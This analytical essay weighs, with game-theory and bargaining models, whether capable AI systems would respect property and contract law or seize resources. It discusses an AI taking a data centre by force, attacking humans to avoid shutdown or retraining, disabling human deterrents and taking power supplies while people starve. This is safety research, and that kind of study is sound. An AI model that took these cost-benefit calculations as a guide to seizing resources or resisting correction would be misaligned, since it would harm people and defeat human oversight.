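# Why powerful agents still value property law and contract when they could seize resources

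## What the law offers an agent that could act outside it

Property law settles who may use a thing, keep others away from it and sell it. Contract law lets people and firms make promises that a court will enforce. Both clearly appeal to anyone whom a stronger neighbour might rob, but what they offer that neighbour is less obvious. States and armed groups have long been in the stronger position, and people increasingly debate whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be too and, if so, whether they would have reasons of their own to stay within the law.

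Suppose an AI system that needs computing power could either rent machines in a data centre or seize them by breaking into the controls, locking out the operators and holding the site against attempts to retake it. Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues for renting because it is faster. Companies boosted by AI could in theory build their own civilisation in the desert, he writes, but they would go faster by leasing car factories and power from the humans who already have them. This is a good reason to rent rather than build, but not yet a reason to rent rather than seize, since a successful seizure also provides a finished factory.

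### What legal standing gives its holder

Legal standing here means the capacity to own property, make enforceable contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. The holder need not be human. Delaware, the US state where many large companies incorporate, gives every corporation formed under its code the power to sue and be sued in its corporate name and to buy, lease, own and sell property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AI systems a similar package of property, contract and tort rights.

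According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full ownership combines the rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it and to sell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* adds that owners can decide what happens to the thing without explaining themselves to anyone, and can pass that authority on. An agent that seizes a data centre can use it, and can keep others out for as long as its defences last, but it has no title to sell. A buyer would get a building that the old owner still claims, and would have to take over its defence.

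Contract rights matter most where one side has to perform first. If an AI system pays a year's rent on computers in advance and no court will hear its claims, the owner does best by keeping the money and switching the computers off. The AI can foresee this, so it never pays and the deal never happens. If a court will enforce the lease, an owner who breaks it owes damages, and keeping the bargain becomes the better choice. Swapping goods for money at the same moment would avoid the problem, but a year of computing can't be delivered all at once, and Salib and Goldstein point out that relying on such swaps severely limits the deals anyone can make.

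Tort law covers civil wrongs, such as damage to a person or to property. Without it, Salib and Goldstein argue, human offers to an AI would look more like threats, because the humans could destroy it if it refused. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which concentrated on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because it could extort their money by threatening them with trial. Its victims had to surrender all their assets. Foreign merchants grew wary of dealing with Portuguese ones, since nobody could recover a loan from a debtor in the Inquisition's prisons.

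An AI system today has none of these rights, because the law treats it as property. Anyone who makes a deal with it can break the deal without penalty. Its owner can take whatever it earns, forbid it to deal with others, break a promise to share the proceeds, or delete it. Salib and Goldstein expect the police and the courts to side with the owner if the AI resists.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will become "consumers of law", using contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others, and that some will also write, interpret and administer it. Seizure, or expropriation, means taking an owner's resources without consent or payment, by force, by fraud or by changing the rules. An agent that helps write the law could therefore take a data centre by statute instead of by force.

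### Comparing compliance with seizure

An agent's outside option is what it can get by leaving or breaking an arrangement. For a tenant strong enough to take the building, the outside option is seizure. Salib and Goldstein insist that the question is not whether an AI would win a conflict with humans. It is whether the expected value of disempowering them exceeds the expected value of continued cooperation. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, begins from a rougher version of the same sum: a creature with the power to take someone's property would seem to do so when the property's value, less the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. A fuller version looks like this:

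Value of seizure = (p × S) − F − T − P

Here p is the chance that the seizure succeeds, S is the value of what survives it, F is the cost of fighting, T is the value of the trade that the seizure ends, and P is the expected cost of later punishment. An agent keeps to the law when the lawful deal is worth more than the expected gain from seizure minus these costs. The value of the lawful deal excludes future trade because T already counts the loss of that trade as a cost of seizure.

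Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. A year in the data centre is worth 100 to the AI and the rent is 60, so renting leaves it with 40. A seizure has an 80% chance of working, but the fight would wreck a quarter of the machines, so the expected haul is 0.8 × 75, or 60. Fighting costs 10, which leaves 50 and makes seizing better than renting. But if seizing also loses the AI 15 in future business with the owner and 10 in expected punishment, its value drops to 25, and renting is better even though the AI is just as strong as before.

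Lost trade and punishment both come later. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to account for such future losses. Suppose two agents have neighbouring warehouses, and each day each agent either raids the other's stock or leaves it alone. If neither raids, each earns 4. If only one raids, it earns 6 and the other earns 0. If both raid, each earns 1.

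On any single day, an agent gains more by raiding, whether its neighbour holds back (6 rather than 4) or raids (1 rather than 0). So both raid and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each. Mutual raiding is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own.

The outcome can change if the game repeats with no fixed last day. Suppose each agent holds off until the other raids, and then raids every day afterwards. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff tomorrow is worth relative to the same payoff today. Holding off forever is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, or 4/(1 − δ). Raiding brings 6 today and 1 on each later day, for a total of 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding off is at least as good whenever δ is 0.4 or more. At δ = 0.5, holding off is worth 8 and raiding 7. At δ = 0.3, the totals are about 5.7 and 6.4, so an agent this impatient raids.

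For patient agents, respect for property is a Nash equilibrium even without a court. Mutual raiding is also an equilibrium, and the neighbours settle into one or the other depending on what each expects the other to do. Respect for property also depends on there being no known last day. If both knew which day was the last, both would raid on it. With no future cooperation to protect, they would also raid the day before, and by the same reasoning on every earlier day.

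Discounting also limits how much future trade can be worth. At δ = 0.5, a payoff of 4 in every round forever is worth 8 today, so no amount of trade can outweigh a one-off prize of 9. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade before cooperation came out ahead. That is true only if the agent is patient enough, because a less patient agent would gain more from the one-off prize however many rounds of trade it gave up.

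### Three claims that need separate arguments

The warehouse example assumes a victim who can raid back tomorrow. Many victims cannot, which is why it helps to keep apart three claims that discussions of AI and property often merge:

- Strong agents need some property rules among themselves.
- A strong agent gains from holding legal standing.
- A strong agent will respect what the weak own.

A farmer and his neighbours leave each other's land alone. He sells eggs under contract and can sue a neighbour who steals his crop, so his legal standing is worth a good deal to him. He also takes the eggs from under his hens every morning. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that nobody who watched a man do this would conclude that he was a thief. By the same logic, two AI systems could agree on who owns which data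 centre, trade with each other and punish cheating, and still take the power station of a human town that neither of them fears. Property rules would still work well between the AIs, and each would still benefit from its legal standing, even though none of this protected the town.

Anyone who expects law to protect humans therefore needs a reason why the rules that the strong keep among themselves would also cover the weak. In *Prefer Law to Values*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2009, the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could have a long and prosperous future if vastly more capable robots kept the peace with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves. He compared this future to choosing a country to retire in, where the retiree has few skills to sell and mostly wants the locals to respect property. His argument depends almost entirely on the law being the same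 for both. *The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) suggests that self-interest might keep it the same, because AIs that expropriated humans would weaken confidence in the rules that protect their own holdings. A farmer who takes eggs from hens doesn't make the neighbours doubt their own property rights, but hens never held title to anything, while humans hold title to nearly everything an AI system might want. The farm analogy therefore shows that a law for the strong alone is possible, but not that it is likely.

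Dwarkesh argues that humanity's stake in the future depends on the survival of today's laws and contracts, and that AIs will support those laws if working within them serves the AIs' interests. But an AI might well find that working within the law serves its interests and still prefer a version that excludes the human shareholders.

### Dominance, and three levels of power

Dominance is the ability to win a conflict, so it depends on who the opponents are. Suppose four agents have strengths of 10, 7, 6 and 1, and that strengths add up when agents join forces. The strongest can defeat any one of the others, but not the middle two together, who have a combined strength of 13. Whether the weakest agent keeps its property may depend less on the gap between 10 and 1 than on whether the middle two would come to its aid. Grace makes this point about her own opening calculation, in which she considers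 one powerful AI dealing with one person and then assumes that the result carries over to many of each. She argues that only an agent stronger than everyone else combined can ignore the law altogether.

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems by their power relative to humanity as a whole.

| Level | Position relative to humans | Effect of granting private law rights |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Humans can reliably control the system, however far its goals conflict with theirs | Little, since an attack would probably fail anyway |
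| Moderate | The system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict could go badly for it | Potentially large |
| High | The system could reliably overpower humanity | None, if it also has nothing to gain from trade |

Salib and Goldstein's case for the middle row follows from the comparison above. For a low-power system, p is near zero, so seizure isn't worth attempting and the law has nothing to compete with. If an AI could win while losing almost nothing, and needed nothing from humans, the law would offer it no reason to hold back. An AI between these extremes has a real option to act outside the law but also has something to lose. Rights can then tip the balance, and in Salib and Goldstein's payoff models they do so by adding the gains from repeated trade.

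Part of this result comes from the definitions. Salib and Goldstein first call a system high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity. They later add that it must have nothing left to gain from trading with humans, and they allow that even a superintelligent system might not meet that condition. Under the stricter definition, it follows almost automatically that law is useless to high-power systems. The definition leaves open how wide the middle range of power is, but they think it is very wide.

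The scale also leaves out other AI systems. Salib and Goldstein model "humans" and "AIs" as two single players, reasoning that the first human-level AI may be the only one that matters. If several rival systems exist, one of them could dominate humanity and still lose to a coalition of the others. That system would be in the top row of the table but might still have good reason to care about property law.

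### Instrumental reasons and their limits

These reasons all concern law's instrumental value, its worth as a means to something else. An agent that respects property for its own sake doesn't need them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, gives the example of a hypothetical AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. He argues that at roughly human capability, such an AI would do badly by stealing or committing fraud, because imprisonment or deactivation would stop it from acquiring paperclips. With property rights, it could buy or manufacture them. Barnett concedes that this wouldn't sway an AI whose final goal is to steal, but he thinks such agents are a small subset of those possible. He argues that people with very different preferences mostly live together in peace, and that the right legal structure would give most agents strong incentives to do the same.

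In a reply to Barnett, Steven Byrnes objected that an instrumental reasoner can decide case by case whether to obey the law. If owning property yields more paperclips than owning none, then owning property and secretly releasing a pandemic might yield more still. Byrnes imagines an AI that expects to double its net worth if the humans on the other side of a contract die. It might well kill them, even with a 40% chance of getting caught. He adds that most people never make such calculations because they badly want to fit into their culture, and he sees no reason to expect the same of powerful AIs.

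Byrnes's objection means that the comparison has to consider each crime separately. An AI with valuable property and a long record of honest trade has more to lose from any crime that others can trace to it. But if nobody is likely to trace the crime, the expected punishment and the expected loss of trade both shrink towards zero.

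## The costs and risks of taking by force

A seizure can fail, and the fighting takes effort and may damage the prize, even if nobody punishes the attacker or stops trading with them. Wars between states have the same drawbacks, and states have no court or police force above them to punish the attacker. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war anyway. If both sides know that a war will be destructive, they would do better to agree in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning, because they would keep what the war would have destroyed.

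### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two people who have to divide $100. They can keep any split they agree on, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each, so neither should accept less. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

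The same reasoning works with other numbers. Suppose side A wins with probability p, and war causes losses of a to A and b to B, both as fractions of what is at stake. A expects p − a from war, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both prefer peace whenever a peaceful division gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This range has width a + b, so as long as war causes some loss, some peaceful division is better for both sides.

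Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win. Neither side can prefer an even chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed half. And the sides must be able to divide the prize finely enough to reach a split within the range. Fearon thinks this last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because one side can usually pay the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts.

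Salib and Goldstein apply the model to a war between humans and AIs that is certain to destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects 0.5 × 80%, or 40%, from fighting. Peace saves the 20% that war would destroy, so each side prefers a settlement that gives it more than 40%. Humans could get between 40% and 60% in such a settlement.

That result depends heavily on the even odds. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein writes the value of war to a side as p(1 − d), where p is its probability of winning and d is the share of resources the war destroys. If the stronger side wins with probability 0.95 and the war destroys only 5%, it expects 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, from fighting. The weaker side expects 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Both sides still prefer a settlement inside the bargaining range to war, but the weaker side can keep at most 9.75%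 of the total.

This calculation doesn't include what either side owned beforehand. Suppose the weaker side starts with 60% of the resources. The stronger side would rather fight than leave things as they are, and the weaker side would rather give up most of its property than fight. The weaker side therefore hands over at least 50 of its 60 percentage points without a fight. This is still a seizure, because the owner gives way only to the threat of force. The cost of conflict gives both sides a reason to settle, but the settlement need not preserve the existing distribution of property.

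The stronger side would prefer to leave the weaker side's 60% alone only if war would destroy about 58% of everything. If the weaker side owned 90%, war would have to destroy about 89%. Salib and Goldstein's example gives the two sides even odds and still caps the human share at 60%, but humans now hold title to nearly everything. Lost trade would raise the cap, but losses from fighting don't protect present holdings by themselves.

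### Not knowing the odds

So far both sides have agreed about who would probably win. In Fearon's example, if each person is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Less extreme optimism can have the same effect. In Goldstein's version, each side multiplies its own estimate of its chance of winning by 1 − d, and a settlement exists only if the two results total 1 or less.

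When war destroys 20% of the total, both sides can still prefer a settlement as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1.25. When it destroys 5%, the limit is only about 1.05, so a less destructive war leaves much less room for error. In the example with 95% odds, suppose the weaker side puts its chance of winning at 11% when it is really 5%. That error of six percentage points is enough to start a war it will almost certainly lose, because it will refuse anything below 10.45% (11% of the 95% that survives the war), while the stronger side will leave it no more than 9.75%.

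Fearon doesn't think disagreement about the odds of winning explains war by itself. Two rational sides know that only one estimate of those odds can be right, so they have a reason to compare what they know. But each also has a reason to bluff, because a side that looks stronger gets a better deal. Neither can therefore rely on the other's claims. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Uncertainty makes war possible, but whether a particular dispute leads to war depends partly on chance, and the article compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

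Goldstein expects the odds of a war between humans and AIs to be unusually hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to convert scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, into a chance of military victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might do nothing to a machine, and researchers have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals. Humans may also be overconfident because many doubt that AIs could ever be more than tools. Salib and Goldstein oppose comprehensive privacy rights for AIs partly because privacy would make AI capabilities even harder for humans to judge.

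However, if neither side knows who would win and both put the odds at 50%, there are still deals that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein acknowledges this but doubts that humans and AIs would reach the same estimate, because they may analyse the same evidence in very different ways.

A dislike of risk can widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict. Suppose the stronger side values a share of the total at its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. A 95% chance of winning 95% of the total is then worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 86%, so it would leave the weaker side up to 14%, rather than the 9.75% it would leave if it were indifferent to risk. Barnett's hypothetical paperclip maximiser might value the millionth paperclip as much as the first, in which case the limit stays at 9.75%.

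### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Contest models derive each side's chance of winning, which the bargaining model takes as given, from the effort each side puts into fighting. In the basic formula in *The theory of contests*, a survey of this work, a side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by the total effort of both. A side that puts in 30 units of effort against an opponent's 10 therefore wins three times in four. In the models that matter here, effort that goes into fighting can't also go into production, so each side has to divide its resources between the two.

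Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side in a conflict often gains ground on the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He thought this helped to explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

In a simple example, side A has 80 units of labour and side B has 20. Each unit either grows one sack of grain or goes into fighting, and the two sides then divide the whole harvest in proportion to their fighting efforts. B's best choice is to grow nothing and put all 20 units into fighting. A's best reply is to fight with 24.7 units and farm with the rest. The harvest is 55.3 sacks, of which A gets 30.6 and B gets 24.7. B ends up with more than the 20 sacks it would have grown if the two had left each other alone.

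B fights this hard because it keeps only 0.45 of each sack it grows, while its last unit of fighting wins it about 0.68 of a sack. A could win a bigger share by fighting harder, but each further unit of fighting would add less to that share than the one before and take another sack out of a harvest that is mostly A's.

Hirshleifer's paradox fails when conflict is decisive enough, because the richer side then gains ground. Conflict is more decisive when a lead in effort produces a larger lead in results. Contest models often represent this by raising both efforts to a power m before comparing them. A side that makes twice the effort has odds of 2 to 1 when m = 1, and 16 to 1 when m = 4. Better weapons can also overturn the paradox, even when conflict isn't very decisive. The table shows the outcome for the same two sides in each case, if both make their best choices.

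| Type of conflict | A's fighting effort | B's fighting effort | Harvest | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low decisiveness (m = 1) | 24.7 | 20 | 55.3 | 55% |
| High decisiveness (m = 4) | 30.6 | 20 | 49.4 | 85% |
| Low decisiveness, but A's weapons are 100 times as effective | 3.8 | 20 | 76.2 | 95% |

A started with 80% of the resources, so its share falls in the first row and rises in the other two. In the last row it spends less than 5% of its labour on fighting and takes almost everything. The poorer side therefore gets little protection from fighting harder if its opponent has far better weapons, or if a small early lead would decide the war. People also worry most about a very capable AI in those circumstances.

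Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model on 279 people in 24 laboratory experiments. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, while others had a randomly chosen partner in each round. Participants overwhelmingly settled at the Nash equilibrium, although they could have earned more as a group by cooperating. They drifted somewhat towards cooperation, more so with fixed partners and by the sixteenth round, and Durham and colleagues took this as a sign that people were learning to cooperate. The experiments also supported the paradox of power.

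In these contests, the two sides couldn't negotiate to avoid a fight. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, ran an experiment in which they could. Participants divided their resources between production and protection and then bargained. If they failed to agree, the winner of the fight took everything. Most spent more on preparing for a fight than was in their interest, yet many compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. A settlement can thus prevent a battle even though both sides still spend resources on arming for it. A strong agent would save those resources only if it could trust the settlement enough to disarm.

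### Who pays for the fighting

All these models assume that whoever decides to fight also suffers the losses. Fearon leaves out wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he thinks such wars are very important in practice.

*Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, models relations between Native Americans and settlers in the United States. Each side compares what it could gain by fighting over land with what it could gain by negotiating. Fighting becomes more likely when one side can fight with less loss of life or money, or when the two sides disagree about who would win. Anderson and McChesney found that treaties were more common than battles in the country's early decades, but that battles far outnumbered treaties in the second half of the nineteenth century.

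"Raid or Trade? An Economic Model of Indian-White Relations" argues that the growth of a standing army partly explains why the United States shifted from buying Native American land to taking it by force in the nineteenth century. When settlers relied on a local militia, they did much of the fighting themselves, so buying land often looked like the better choice. A standing army shifted the fighting to professional soldiers and the expense to distant taxpayers. Settlers could then gain from a war they would never have paid for themselves, even if it cost the country as a whole more than the land was worth.

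However, the counts of treaties and battles are a poor guide to whether anyone respected Native American property. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the Southeast. The Cherokee government rejected it, but the US Army forced most of the remaining Cherokees off the land in 1838. This still counts as a treaty. Many other tribes signed treaties because they expected to lose even more by fighting, as the bargaining model predicts for a side with little chance of winning. The counts after 1871 are also hard to interpret, because Congress stopped making treaties with tribes that year, so there were no new ones however damaging either side expected a war to be.

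### Whether the weak can make victory expensive

A side that can't win may still be able to destroy what the winner would take. Salib and Goldstein point to scorched earth, in which a retreating army burns its own crops so the enemy can't eat them. In the example with 95% odds, suppose the weaker side could destroy half of all resources if it lost. The stronger side would then expect only 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, from war. The most the weaker side could keep in peace would rise from 9.75% to 52.5%, even though it was no more likely to win.

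Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They let defeated players destroy resources after a conflict. In games without repeated interaction, this could lead people to put less effort into fighting, which could leave the group as a whole better off.

Burning crops also starves the people who grew them, so the threat is hard to believe while they still hope to survive. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could partly avoid this problem with AIs, because the two value different things. They propose a "dead-hand" system that humans could trigger in an emergency to cripple the world's production of cutting-edge AI chips. This might do severe harm to an AI but only modest harm to humans, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

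An AI planning an attack would have good reason to disable such a system first. If it could do so nine times out of ten, the threat to destroy half of everything would raise the largest share the weaker side could keep to only about 14%. Salib and Goldstein are right that an imperfect deterrent still makes war less attractive, but an unreliable one does so only slightly. The deterrent also fails if the attacker doesn't know about it or already has all the chips it needs.

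Insurgency also makes it harder for the stronger side to hold what it has taken. Durham and colleagues mention Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation defeating a larger one. But an insurgency works best against an occupier that wants to govern the population or use its labour. An AI that wanted only the power stations could try to remove the people instead. Salib and Goldstein expect each side in a conflict between humans and AI to try to permanently disempower the other, because a defeated enemy that survives can regroup and strike back.

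The main objection is that a sufficiently capable agent could win too quickly and cleanly for anyone to damage the resources it wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is possible in principle. They argue that an AI would face a negligible cost of conflict only if its weapons were cheap to make, devastated humans, left the world's resources untouched, and acted before humans could respond. They think only an extremely powerful AI would meet that standard. Goldstein similarly says that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the cost of conflict shrinks as the gap in power grows.

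However, their standard is stricter than necessary. Seizure can be worthwhile for an AI even without a victory free of losses, as long as it expects to lose less than it gains, and the more humans own, the more it can gain. With a 95% chance of winning, an AI that started with a tenth of the world's resources could accept the destruction of more than four-fifths of everything and still expect to come out ahead. The losses from war would give it a good reason to threaten before attacking and to accept a surrender, but not to leave human property alone.

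Taking by force is also much less destructive and risky when the target is one owner rather than all of humanity. An AI that breaks into the controls of a single data centre wants the machines to keep running, and may take them with almost no damage. The owner has no army and can't credibly threaten to wreck the world's chip factories over one building. An AI that could never risk a war with humanity might therefore be willing to steal a data centre, if the damage and risk of using force were all that deterred it.

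## The gains from trade that seizure would end

A powerful AI could seize a data centre from an owner who couldn't fight it off, but it would lose the repairs, spare parts and newer chips that the owner would have gone on supplying. Salib and Goldstein base most of their case for AI rights on losses like these, and they develop it through a series of simple game-theory models.

### Attack, exploit or trade

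The first game represents humans and a capable AI under present law. The AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from its owner's. The owner would gain by shutting it down or retraining it, and the AI would gain by making sure nobody can. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
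| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These numbers reflect four assumptions: a successful attacker gets to use what the other side would have consumed, fighting destroys part of the total, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. As with the neighbours and their warehouses, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The neighbours could punish a raid the next day, but here an attacker tries to disempower the other side permanently, so the victim may never be able to retaliate.

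One possible remedy is to forbid humans from deleting an AI or changing its goals, while still letting them use it for their own purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this arrangement, humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either attacks or obeys.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

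An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it. But this peace is fragile, because the law produces it by moving 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to the AI. If a one-sided attack had been worth only 3,999 in the first game, humans would have had to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI. Humans would also always have a reason to withdraw the AI's rights, because they lose whatever the AI gains from those rights.

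Trade adds to the total instead. But a single sale is still a prisoner's dilemma if no court will enforce it, as the middle column of the table below shows. The buyer's payoff comes first.

| What the two sides do | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the goods | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Seller delivers, buyer keeps the money | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
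| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A contract cuts a cheater's payoff from 5 to 2, so the sale goes ahead and the total payoff rises from 2 to 6. The same logic applies to the AI that pays its rent in advance.

Nobody could enforce a contract between humans and the AI not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no working court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore look to ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, which a court could enforce one at a time.

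In Salib and Goldstein's last game, each side chooses in every round whether to trade or attack. If both trade, each earns 3. A side that attacks while the other is trading gets 5,000, and the game ends. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is worth more than an attack. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so each side also needs to expect the other to trade.

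### Testing the 1,667 rounds

That total weights payoffs in every round equally. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, and at 0.99 it is worth 300, so in both cases trade never overtakes an attack. In the narrow range between 0.9994 and 1, discounting only increases the number of rounds trade needs to overtake an attack, as Salib and Goldstein expect. At 0.9995, for example, it needs 3,583 rounds.

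The patience this requires depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade once a year, the AI must value next year's payoff at 99.94% of this year's, which takes extraordinary patience. If they trade every day, it only needs to value a payoff a year away at about 80% of one today. The number of rounds therefore matters less than the income from trade relative to what the AI could seize. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year will prefer trade if a year of it is worth more than about 5% of what it could seize.

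Trade might also end for other reasons. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each round of learning to do without its human partner. Even a perfectly patient AI would then value future trade at only 3,000. A predictable end is worse, as it was for the neighbours with the warehouses. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib accepts that if both sides could foresee an early end to worthwhile trade, they would probably fight now.

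The model also makes late attacks look less attractive than they would be. An attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it happens, so an AI that attacks after 1,000 rounds loses the 3,000 it has already earned. In the appendix to Salib and Goldstein's article, the game has three rounds, trade yields 4 a round and a one-sided attack yields 10. After two rounds of trade, a third brings the total to 12, while an attack would set it at 10. But if the attacker could keep the 8 it had already earned, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18. An AI that has used its computing time to solve a problem still has the solution after an attack, so only the prospect of losing future trade can deter it.

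The combined game also leaves out income that would make attacking less attractive. In the first game, two sides that leave each other alone get 3,000 each from their own resources. They would presumably keep that income while trading, but the combined game counts only the 3 per round from trade. If peace is worth 3,000 to begin with, trade only has to make up the remaining 2,000. That takes 667 rounds without discounting, or a δ above 0.9985 with discounting.

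A harder problem is that Salib and Goldstein don't say what period the 5,000 covers. They say that a winner gains control of everything that survives the conflict, but not over how long they value it. Comparing the 5,000 with the value of endless trade is fair if it includes all future income from the seized assets. If it includes only the immediate gains, the model makes seizure look far worse than it is.

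In the earlier data centre example, renting leaves the AI with 40 a year. If it could seize the centre and run it just as well alone, it would get the full 100. Suppose the fight costs 150 at the start. Seizure then gains the AI an extra 60 a year, which is worthwhile if δ is above 0.6. Here patience makes the AI more likely to seize, because the cost comes first and the income later. But if the centre would yield only 30 a year without the owner's engineers, renting is better however patient the AI is. So the result depends less on the number of rounds than on whether the owner supplies something the AI can't seize along with the building.

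### Why a stronger partner might still hire people

Humans could sell AIs resources, such as land that an AI might put to better use than its owner does. Salib and Goldstein point out that this kind of trade lasts only until the resources have reached whoever values them most. After that, peace depends on whether human work is still worth paying for. People may stay better than AIs at some tasks for a while, but Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last, so their long-run argument relies on comparative advantage.

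Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost billing, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

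In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) applied this reasoning to people working alongside AI systems that outperform them at everything. Salib and Goldstein build on his argument. Alice turns work down because her time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it still needs chips to run the copies and energy to power the chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, using one to control a maintenance robot leaves one fewer for finding primes, so the AI may prefer to pay a person to look after its servers. If energy is scarce, however, the person competes with the AI for it.

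The answer can change sharply with prices. Suppose a robot needs one hour of chip time and one kilowatt-hour of energy to do a job, while a human needs no chips but uses 20 kilowatt-hours on food, heating and transport.

| Scarce resource | Price of a chip-hour | Price of a kilowatt-hour | Cost of the robot | Cost of supporting the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $50 | $0.10 | $50.10 | $2 |
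| Energy | $1 | $5 | $6 | $100 |

If chips were scarce, the AI could pay the worker 20 times the cost of their energy and still save money, but if energy were scarce, it would lose money even at a subsistence wage. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might instead build fusion reactors, which would leave chips scarce. But it might just as well build more chip factories, and then energy could become scarce again.

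Even when hiring people makes sense, comparative advantage doesn't set their wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* stresses that it determines who should do which task to maximise output, not whether the pay will cover a person's food. Horses kept some uses after the invention of the car, but their numbers have fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890 and by about 90% in Europe. When Filan raised the same worry, Salib agreed that wages could fall below subsistence and that explaining a task to a human might take an AI more effort than the help was worth. Smith later complained that readers had taken him to promise well-paid work for humans, when he had only argued that it was possible.

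*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people are unlikely to lose their economic value as horses did, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, can use new technology to become more productive, and will control the wealth that AI creates. The last reason can't help explain why a powerful agent would respect property, because it assumes that AIs won't seize people's wealth.

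### Taking the land instead of hiring the worker

Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no dealings. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objects that the principle doesn't show trade is better than taking what the other side has. Europeans could profit from trading with Native Americans, but the land might still be worth more to them than anything its inhabitants would produce.

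Yudkowsky's example of comparative advantage can show how much more an agent might gain by seizing goods than by trading for them. The country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which would take Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50 if they worked alone. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, the totals drop to 25 and 45, so trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia took the 15 hot dogs without giving any buns in return, it would work only 17 hours, eight fewer than with trade.

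Yudkowsky also considers a superintelligence that could capture all of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of the total, which he compares to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit he could get for less elsewhere. Similarly, for trade to be worthwhile, humans would have to use their sunlight to produce more of what the superintelligence wanted than it could produce with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

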